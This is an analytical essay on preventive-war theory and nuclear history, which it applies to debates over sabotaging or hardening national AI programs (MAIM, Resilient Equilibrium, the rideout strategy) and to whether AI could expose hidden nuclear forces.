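where p₁ and p₂ are the growing state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and d is the weight it gives to next year. In the example the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01. If the growing state's chance rose only from 30 to 34 per cent, the left side would be 0.006 and there would be no attack, because one year of generous terms would make up for the loss.

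In this account, the declining state may attack because, as Fearon writes, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect that rival to attack. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the weaker side must promise its temporarily stronger rival enough to keep it from attacking, but will certainly want to break that promise later if power shifts far and fast enough. Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks, and behind disputes over things that affect future strength, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938.

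### How visible building sets a deadline

Protection fits this model even though it does not help a state invade its neighbors. Protecting the weapons lowers the rival's chance of destroying them, and so reduces what the rival could gain by threatening to do so.

A government that is unsure about its rival usually has good reasons to wait. The rival's program may run into trouble, its leaders may change, or talks may succeed. The government loses little by waiting as long as it can still attack next year if the news is bad. Photographs of half-dug tunnels suggest a date after which an attack would no longer work. The government then has to decide on the evidence it has by that date, and faster digging leaves it less time to gather more.

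Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro take a more hopeful view of visibility in a paper discussed in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance). They point out that states choose whether to arm, and a state has no reason to start a program if a rival can see it clearly and would attack to stop it. War comes when the rival cannot tell whether the state is arming, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that Iraq had given up years before. This is a good argument about the decision to start a program, but it is less reassuring about a program that is already well under way, or one whose owner doubts that the rival will attack.

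### American talk of preventive war, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the first country to have a nuclear advantage that its leaders knew would not last. It alone had atomic bombs until August 1949. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were among those who thought that the time to confront Stalin was before the monopoly ended. The idea was also widespread among American planners, as Gentile has shown, but they often expressed it cryptically because it violated a strong national ideal of never striking first.

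Officials who spoke more openly about starting a war got into trouble. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wrote privately to his secretary of state that they might one day have to consider whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment.

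By the next summer Eisenhower had rejected preventive war. At a news conference on 11 August 1954, he called it "an impossibility today" and asked how anyone could have such a war if it left several cities in ruins.

That December, a draft policy for the National Security Council (1954) estimated that within about five years the Soviet Union would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States. It might have intercontinental missiles by 1963, or by 1960 at the earliest. The planners did not think the Soviet Union would then launch a surprise attack, unless it believed it could destroy American retaliatory power. They expected it to push harder for local gains, backed by force, which is very close to the worse peace that Fearon describes. They thought only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop Soviet growth, and they considered military action unacceptable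 to the United States and its main allies. A passage in brackets warned that if Soviet leaders thought the United States was bent on war, they might feel they had to start one first. A later National Security Council report, written during "relative nuclear parity", again ruled out preventive war.

These planners worried about Soviet bombs and missiles, and hardly at all about Soviet shelters. They wanted to protect the American retaliatory force from a knockout blow, and a secure force made it easier for its owner to tolerate a rival's growth.

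They also had practical reasons for restraint. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon had reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by themselves bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. In terms of Fearon's model, the United States never had as much to gain from attacking during its atomic monopoly as it appeared to.

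### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

The argument returned when China approached its first nuclear test. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace how far the argument went. In January 1963 Bundy told the head of the CIA that Kennedy expected a Chinese bomb to upset world politics in a way the United States could not accept. Kennedy expected the Chinese to be America's main antagonists from the late 1960s on, and he feared for the American position in Asia. Like the planners of 1954, he was thinking mostly about what a stronger rival could demand.

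The Joint Chiefs thought overt force against China's nuclear program was unrealistic without at least Soviet approval. In July 1963 Kennedy therefore had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, explore whether Khrushchev would act against the program himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men that far inland without the Chinese shooting them down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

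Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, completed the most careful study in April 1964. He thought that an attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. China would then start again, probably underground and behind stronger air defenses. On this view, attacking an exposed program early is likely to lead to a protected one.

He also doubted that the United States had found all the targets, and he had more reason to doubt it than he knew. American analysts believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson considered unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. Baotou was the site he thought a sabotage team might be able to destroy, and even a fully successful raid there would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

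An earlier study of his had already suggested that waiting was tolerable. Because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America, Chinese leaders would have to worry about losing their few weapons and would probably behave cautiously. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry", according to a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). This implies that for some years after the first Chinese test, the United States would still be able to attack a small and exposed Chinese arsenal if it had to. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three of its biggest cities would devastate the United States far more than China.

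On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's advisers concluded that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed. They left open the options of attacking the nuclear sites if war broke out and of acting jointly with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss joint action. Johnson was running as the candidate of peace in a presidential election seven weeks away. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

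Burr and Richelson also found one proposal to destroy a survivable force. In the spring of 1965 American naval intelligence predicted that China would have a missile submarine within a few years, able to reach Hawaii and possibly the West Coast. Paul Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, and other navy officials proposed sinking it on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s, so a government that acted on the forecast could have started a war more than fifteen years before the threat existed.

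### Moscow asks about a strike in 1969

The Soviet Union had twice turned down American approaches but later raised the subject itself. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier but still had few weapons that could reach Soviet cities. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. He suggested that such a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao.

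President Nixon had told his advisers a few days earlier that it was not in America's interest to let the Soviet Union smash China, and his administration gave Moscow no encouragement. On 11 September the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviet threat was serious. It may have been a bluff to get China to negotiate, which China then did. A real attack faced large obstacles, since the Soviet Union would have been at war with a country of about 800 million people along an enormous border, and a single overlooked missile could have destroyed a Soviet city. Davydov reportedly argued that China would pose a threat later, which is a preventive motive, but there is no good evidence that plans for Chinese silos or submarines determined the timing. The scare gave China another reason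 to hide its weapons, and China later kept many of its missiles in caves.

### Why most windows closed without an attack

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor looked only at wars, so his claim does not show how often states attack when they are about to lose the chance. In the nuclear age, they have usually let the chance pass. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but neither attacked. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and neither country could retaliate heavily.

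One explanation is that an attack rarely removes the problem. Fearon's model assumes that the winner of a war settles the dispute permanently, whereas Robert Johnson expected to gain four or five years and then face the same choice again, against a harder target. That makes attacking now much less attractive than the formula suggests. Another explanation is that the state losing its advantage could tolerate the loss, because it had its own retaliatory force and could expect to deter its rival. Gentile's national ideal and the views of allies made it politically harder to attack first. The deadline for attacking was also uncertain. When analysts cannot agree whether a program will be safe from attack in three years or ten, it is hard to see any one month as the last chance.

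It is hard to say which of these mattered most, since they all favored restraint in the American cases. None of them guarantees restraint against a weaker state without nuclear weapons.

Fearon also suggests that the growing state may do better by giving up some of its future strength, so that its rival has less to fear from waiting. Iran did this for a time.

### Fordow and the zone of immunity

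In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant called Fordow inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or, if it goes much further, material for bombs. Iran had kept the plant secret, as Debs and Monteiro's argument implies a state that fears an attack would do. The main halls lay under perhaps 80 meters of rock, too deep for any of Israel's conventional bombs to reach.

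In late 2011 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, began to warn that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", in which its nuclear program would be too well protected and too spread out for Israel to stop. Iran could enter this zone whether or not it had decided to build a bomb, so the deadline depended on how soon it got its centrifuges working inside a mountain. By January 2012 some of them were. Barak expected Israel to lose its ability to act alone if it waited. The United States had heavier bombs and could wait longer, and the two allies argued through 2012 about how much time was left.

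Israel did not attack. Several of its military and intelligence chiefs opposed an attack, ministers disagreed, and the Obama administration pressed for more time for sanctions and talks. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and accepted wider inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The inspections provided some assurance beyond Iran's promise, but the United States could not guarantee that it would keep its own side of the agreement. President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the following year.

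On 13 June 2025, more than thirteen years after Barak's first warnings, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defenses, commanders and scientists. Its government said that Iran was close to a bomb, although American intelligence had not found that Iran had decided to build one. Iran was also unusually weak. Israel had destroyed much of its air defense in October 2024 and had badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate. Israel therefore attacked partly because Iran had just become more vulnerable, and partly because time to stop its nuclear program seemed to be running out. Fordow, built inside a mountain, was still beyond Israel's reach, but American bombers struck it on 22 June with very large penetrating bombs.

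An early American intelligence report put the delay to Iran's program at a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Both estimates are shorter than the delay Robert Johnson had expected from an attack on China. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Iran kept working on a site near Natanz that may be deeper than Fordow.

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a larger war against Iran, and this time both governments argued publicly that they would soon lose the chance to strike effectively. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran was building new underground sites that would make its missile and nuclear programs immune within months. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that in a year or so Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could do anything about its nuclear program.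 These statements are weaker evidence of motive than the secret memos of the 1960s, because leaders who have just started a war need to explain why it could not wait. If Netanyahu's account is accurate, though, the strikes of June 2025 led Iran to build underground, as Johnson predicted China would, and that construction became a reason to strike again eight months later.

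## Is a protected AI program more like a missile submarine or a missile defense?

The governments that bombed Iran feared what its nuclear program might produce in a few years. A government might attack a rival's AI program for a similar reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the common name for the nuclear stalemate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

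MAIM works only while AI programs remain vulnerable to sabotage. Several of its critics at RAND draw on the same Cold War history but conclude that states should protect their programs.

### Why would a state attack an AI program?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe two dangers that could lead a state to attack. A rival that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate everyone else and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation. Or the rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies and enemies alike. They think the most likely route to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and design their own successors. A small lead could then quickly grow into one that nobody could close.

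A rival therefore has reason to fear the program whether it succeeds or goes wrong. Promises do not help much, for the reason Fearon gave. Hendrycks and Khoja note that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that the United States could try to bind itself by writing into the specifications of its AI models that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a model without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept so strict a limit. A rival would also need a way to check that the models contained the rule.

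Hendrycks and Khoja call such an attack preemption. In nuclear strategy it would mostly count as prevention, because the rival need not be about to attack anyone.

Delaney has estimated how likely this is to work as MAIM predicts. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that the threat works as predicted and a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they imply that the threat would lead to a wider confrontation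 about twice for every three times it succeeds.

Others doubt the motive would be so strong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, wrote a chapter on preventing such attacks for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He points out that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, if they expected to copy it quickly and put it to better use. In that case they would want to spy on the American program and have little reason to wreck it.

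### The case for staying vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already disrupt one another's leading AI projects. The data centers are too large and produce too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. A state that objected to a rival's project would start with mild interference and escalate only if the rival continued, so each step would also serve as a warning. Its threats would mainly target intelligence recursion, to push the rival toward slower and safer methods. States that could stop each other's projects would also have a reason to accept inspections, which might eventually replace much of the spying and sabotage.

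Hardening would undo this arrangement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare hardening to missile defense and cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a model for agreeing not to build such defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state hardened its program while refusing inspections and negotiations, its rivals could take this as confirmation of hostile intentions.

Delaney argues that a government wanting MAIM to succeed should build its data centers far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. It should also stop short of the highest tier of computer security, which is meant to keep out even the most capable states. Rivals could then see what the program was doing and disrupt it without missiles. The program could still keep out criminals and weaker states, which partly answers the objection that a laboratory exposed to rivals is exposed to everyone.

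### What the 1972 treaty limited

The ABM Treaty banned missile defenses covering a whole country, but it let each side keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site per side. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down within months of finishing it.

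A simple example shows why cities and silos are treated differently. Two countries, A and B, each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target silo. Country A also has 300 interceptors that never miss. If A places them around its silos and B fires all its missiles at those silos, 700 warheads get through and destroy 560 of them. A has 440 missiles left to retaliate with, compared with 200 without interceptors, so B has less reason to attack.

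If A put the same interceptors around its cities, they would do little against a full attack. But they could stop all of the roughly 200 warheads B would have left after a first strike by A, which gives A a reason to strike first. The treaty also limited silo defenses because their radars and interceptors could become the start of a national defense.

Soviet leaders at first found this reasoning counterintuitive. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara urged Kosygin to limit missile defenses. Kosygin objected that defenses protect people and that the limits should apply to offensive weapons. Governments with AI programs could easily feel the same way about protecting a data center.

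Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare an exposed AI project to an exposed city. A country whose cities are open to retaliation has to behave cautiously, and they argue that the same is true of a country whose AI project is open to sabotage. Protecting the cities or the project frees the country from a restraint that others depend on.

### The case for protection

Michael Mazarr, also a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that this gets the history backward. Nuclear peace, he says, rested on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of first strikes settled policy. Under his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch each other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling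 far behind. Above all, they would make themselves hard to attack successfully. They would hide, disperse, defend and harden the parts of their AI programs and keep spares. They would also improve computer security, protect infrastructure and practice coping with disruption in the rest of society.

Mazarr's strategy relies on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and a working weapon or product. If he is right, neither side will face a moment when it must attack or submit, and a protected program will not be very frightening. He accepts that leaders who believed otherwise might still be tempted to attack, but trusts that the gradual pace will be obvious enough to calm them. But that would require very clear evidence, because governments would have to recognize that progress was gradual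 while it was still going on.

Nuclear history also supports less of his advice than it first appears to. The ability to retaliate that he wants to preserve covers "a wide range of tools", most of which have nothing to do with AI research. A country could keep its nuclear submarines, conventional missiles and power grid secure while leaving its largest AI project open to sabotage. The history of second-strike forces supports protecting the means of retaliation, but it doesn't settle whether to protect the AI project.

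Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also take the Cold War as their model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI companies and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter any AI-enabled weapons its rivals produce. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however AI develops, not to win the AI race or slow it down.

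The second half of that program addresses the motive for attack more directly than physical hardening does. A country that could cope with a rival's new weapons would lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to stop the rival from coming first. Its rival would also gain less from racing. However, countermeasures can also alarm a rival, because a defense against AI-enabled missiles is still a missile defense.

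### Mueller's three ways to prevent an attack

In his 2025 chapter, Mueller separates strategies that people tend to conflate when they compare AI programs with nuclear weapons. As well as denial and punishment, he includes reassurance, which means making peace look good enough that the rival does not want to attack.

Denial includes active defenses, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. It is expensive in advance, and a partly protected program may gain little, because an attacker can go for whatever the owner left exposed. Mueller adds that denial deters only if attacking costs something. This can be put as a rule. Let L be the loss a rival expects if the program goes ahead, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and k the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile when

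s > k / L

If L is 50 and k is 10, the rival attacks only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent, so hardening that reduces the chance from 60 per cent to 15 per cent deters it. But if the rival can interfere secretly, with a k of only 1, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. The same hardening would not deter it then, though it may still limit the damage.

Missile submarines deter a first strike by raising k. If retaliation would make k larger than L, striking first isn't worthwhile even when success is certain.

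Punishment could raise k for attacks on an AI program too. The United States and China already have nuclear and conventional forces that could punish an attacker, and Mueller thinks these forces discourage large attacks on either country's infrastructure. He doubts that they would deter a small or deniable attack, because a threat to answer minor sabotage with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, and the victim may not know whom to punish. Damaging the attacker's own AI program in return may not be enough either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own program in exchange for damage to the leader's more valuable one.

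Mueller considers ways to reassure rivals, from shared research to the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state deliberately leave its AI program vulnerable. He sees two difficulties with deliberate vulnerability. It reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough harm to stop misconduct, and the American program has so much scale, spare capacity and dependence on private companies that making it truly vulnerable would be hard. By contrast, the physics of missile defense made states vulnerable to nuclear attack without anyone's cooperation.

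Mueller concludes that a state cannot "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He still favors many kinds of resilience because, he argues, protecting an AI program gives its owner little extra offensive power. This is true of the protection itself, since a blast wall around a data center threatens nobody. But whether the wall makes a rival less secure depends on what the rival expects the data center to produce, and Mueller is much less alarmed about that than Hendrycks and Khoja are.

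### Would the threat of sabotage work?

The dispute over MAIM began with Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. By Mazarr's account, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress could be good enough to justify starting a war. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side searching the other's work for signs of a breakthrough.

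Another objection concerns incentives. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up under threat or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose success is worth 100 and losing the project is worth 0. Even if sabotage works nine times in ten, carrying on is worth 10 on average. The threat deters only if being sabotaged also does the state further harm of more than about 11. If sabotage works half the time, that further harm has to exceed 100.

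Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The threat might lead the state to choose less dangerous research methods, and it would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. Both effects are plausible, but they would restrain the state's program without deterring it. The second also happens because the state is hardening its program, which MAIM is meant to discourage.

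The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence. Its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, so states seeking a stronger deterrent would drift toward threatening things other than AI. They would then be deterring by punishment rather than denial, with a greater risk of escalation. The essay reports that players in two tabletop exercises often had the United States and China sabotage each other, which slowed both programs without stopping either. The sample is small, and the outcome of an attack in such games depends on what the organizers think is realistic. MIRI also argues that the plan for inspections is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten but is supposed to get them by threatening.

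Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with MAD feature by feature. Nuclear deterrence benefits from an unmistakable trigger, visible attacks, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the consequences, and they think MAIM has none of these. They are unsure whether an AI program could retaliate after an attack, whether the response would succeed, and whether people could keep control of the AI. They add that the threat of sabotage can itself be deterred. American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was more dangerous than American superintelligence. The United States could make that more likely by hardening its program, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear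 rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these comparisons are misplaced because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state would sabotage a project it saw as an imminent threat, whether or not the state had been attacked. The saboteur need not be identifiable either, since a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They consider American action against Iran's nuclear program a better parallel.

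This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM is a poor copy of MAD, but it also removes much of the support that MAIM seemed to draw from the Cold War. If Iran is the closest parallel, the relevant record is that of preventive attacks on weapons programs. Most governments held back from such attacks, and the strikes on Iran delayed its program by a few months or years and pushed construction deeper underground. The ABM Treaty also becomes a weaker precedent, because it protected each side's ability to retaliate, while an agreement not to harden AI programs would protect each side's ability to attack first.

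### Comparing the parts

The two sides in this argument have each picked a piece of nuclear history that resembles a protected AI program in some respects.

| | Missile submarine | Missile defense for cities | Protected AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What survives an attack | The means of retaliation | People and industry | The project |
| What a rival fears from it | Retaliation, if the rival attacks | A first strike by a country that no longer fears retaliation | What the project will produce |
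| What a rival can no longer do | Disarm the owner | Punish the owner | Stop the project |
| Whether the danger grows over time | Slowly, as missiles improve | As coverage spreads | Possibly very fast |

The last two rows matter most. A submarine's missiles harm nobody unless someone orders their use, and a rival that does not attack can expect to live with them indefinitely. Protecting them takes away only the option of disarming their owner, which a peaceful rival did not intend to use. An AI project is different because its owner is still working on it. A rival that leaves it alone may face a far more powerful system a year later, so even a peaceful rival may want to keep the option of disabling the project, which protection would take away.

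One way to test this, based on Schelling's advice to buy a wary partner a padlock, is to ask whether Chinese leaders would pay to protect an American superintelligence project, or American leaders a Chinese one. They might if they shared Mazarr's view that progress will be gradual, but they would refuse if they shared Hendrycks and Khoja's view.

City defense is the closer match in that respect, but it is also imperfect. Missile defense was dangerous in combination with existing offensive missiles, and a country had to start a war to gain from it. The owner of a protected AI project might gain its advantage without a war. Missile defense also had few other uses, whereas the security measures that keep out a rival's saboteurs also keep out thieves and terrorists who might want to steal a dangerous model. A ban on hardening would therefore sacrifice more than the ban on missile defenses did.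 It would also be harder to check, because satellites can detect a large radar under construction but not improvements to a computer network.

### When could an AI program strike back?

The submarine comparison would fit better if the AI program were itself a means of retaliation, as some programs might become. If a government relied on AI to run its cyber operations or direct its conventional forces, a rival that disabled the AI would weaken that government's ability to retaliate. Attacking the AI would then be a form of counterforce, and protecting it would reduce the incentive to strike first.

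A protected AI program would be like a missile submarine only if it met several conditions. It would have to be able to do unacceptable damage by itself, or add a good deal to what other forces could do. Enough of it would have to survive an attack, and the rival would have to know that. It would also have to pass Schelling's test for weapons, which is that it can hurt the enemy but not disarm it. An AI system that could find submarines or break into a nuclear command network would fail that test however well its owner protected it. For now, nuclear states do not need AI to retaliate, because their existing weapons can already do unacceptable damage. Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that advanced AI will change that for a state with well-prepared forces.

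A state might try to protect only the part of its AI program that it would use to retaliate. A finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. A government could therefore keep copies of its existing models at several protected sites, with enough chips to use them in a war, while leaving the huge data centers that train new models open to inspection and sabotage. This would resemble the 1972 bargain, in which each side could protect its retaliatory weapons but not its cities.

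Military AI is hard to separate from AI research. MIRI notes in its essay that AI abilities tend to advance broadly, so a model good at programming is usually also useful for AI research. The protected reserve could run automated researchers instead of military software, and a large enough reserve could continue the recursive AI improvement that a rival feared. A small reserve would be less alarming but less useful in a war. Limiting the number of chips at each protected site might help, if inspectors could count them.

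AI infrastructure can also be what each side threatens to destroy in retaliation. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, a large Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. These attacks hit ordinary cloud services during a war, and neither country was trying to stop the other from building superintelligence. They do show that a government can treat data centers as hostages, in Schelling's sense. But the fear of losing its own data centers did not stop Russia from attacking Ukraine's, and Mueller's remark about the rook and the queen suggests that such hostages restrain both sides only when both have about as much to lose.

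### Does it matter whether one side or both are protected?

In the nuclear case, one protected force was safer than none and two were safer still, but AI programs may not follow that order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leading state has an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race and its rival has a 20 per cent chance. Winning is worth 50 points and losing is worth minus 50. There is also a 10 per cent chance that whoever is racing loses control of the AI, which is worth minus 100 to both sides. If only one program is protected, its owner sabotages the other and carries on alone. If neither is protected, assume that MAIM works and both states hold back.

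| Programs that are protected | Leader expects | Rival expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 17 | −37 |
| The leader's only | 35 | −55 |
| The rival's only | −55 | 35 |

Each state does better by protecting its program, whatever the other does. That was also true of nuclear forces, where the result was good for both states. With AI programs, the rival ends up much worse off than if neither state had protected its program. If the two states were evenly matched, both would be worse off, with −10 points each, and both would have a reason to sign something like the ABM Treaty. The superpowers signed that treaty after the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. A state with a clear lead has less interest in such an agreement. In this example, the leader prefers mutual vulnerability only if the leader puts the chance of losing control above 23 per cent.

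The table leaves out retaliation by other means, which could deter a protected state from sabotaging an exposed one, and it assumes that each side can tell when the other is racing. Its results also depend on how much the winner gains. If Mazarr is right that no single advance will let one country dominate another, the 50 points for winning and losing shrink toward zero. Protection then matters little to the balance between the two states, but the danger of losing control of AI remains, and neither state can protect itself from that danger by hardening its own program.

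## Could advanced AI make hidden nuclear forces vulnerable again?

In the last example, a state gained 50 points by winning the AI race or lost 50 by losing it. Nuclear weapons limit how large those stakes can be, because a state that can still destroy the winner's cities does not have to accept invasion or a new government, however far behind it is in AI. In the earlier example, where attacking means losing 10 points, a rival that expects to lose 50 points to an AI program attacks if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. A rival that expects to keep its deterrent might put that loss at only 12 points, and would then attack only if its chance of success were above 83 per cent.

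Delaney's only reason why China might not expect American superintelligence to strip it of power is that even such a system would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, go further and argue that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who wins the race. If deterrence holds, the winner will not rule the world. The loser could still lose a good deal, because nobody would believe an American threat of nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A secure arsenal therefore reduces the expected loss but does not eliminate it.

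In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to undermine a second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons before their owner can fire them, disable the command system that sends the order to fire, or intercept the missiles in flight. It could also combine these methods by destroying most of the weapons and trying to shoot down the rest.

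### Finding every submarine at once

Seawater blocks nearly all radar and light, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why a search takes so long even with good sensors. A searcher can cover an entire area and still miss a moving submarine, which may have slipped into water already searched. If T is the time needed to cover the area once, the chance of having found the submarine after time t is roughly

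P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

The chance is 63 per cent after one pass and 95 per cent after three, and it never reaches 100.

American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Suppose they use 40 million square kilometers, and an attacker has 1,000 underwater drones that travel at 20 kilometers an hour and detect any submarine within 10 kilometers. Together, the drones can search an area that size in 100 hours. After about twelve and a half days, they have a 95 per cent chance of having found a particular submarine, but only a 60 per cent chance of having found all ten submarines at sea. Real drones would probably do worse, because the range at which passive sonar can hear a submarine appears to be shrinking.

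The attacker must also track each submarine it finds until it has found the others. An hour after the last contact, a submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometers. At the rate assumed earlier, one warhead for every 28 square nautical miles, the attacker would need about four warheads to cover that circle. After six hours it would need more than a hundred. Few drones have the speed and endurance to follow a nuclear submarine for weeks, and a drone that reports its position may give itself away.

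False alarms make tracking harder still. If 1,000 sensors each test their data once a second, they run 3.6 million tests an hour. An error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 360 false alarms an hour, compared with ten real submarines. Better algorithms can lower that rate, and AI is good at such work. But Stefanick points out that when false alarms are dense enough, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. The same limit would apply to a superintelligent AI, which could not recover a signal that noise has erased.

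### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

Some experts think hiding at sea will soon stop working. Gottemoeller (2021), the chief US negotiator of New START, argued that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of vast amounts of data, were making submarines and mobile missiles vulnerable. *Transparent Oceans*, an Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warned that keeping missile submarines hidden might become impossible.

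In the newest study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) disagrees, concluding that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, only AI that processes passive sonar data improved detection, and it did so gradually. Stefanick reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Both assessed known technologies, so their findings are much better evidence about the next ten years of ordinary progress than about what a superintelligence might invent. Winter-Levy notes the same limit in his own assessment.

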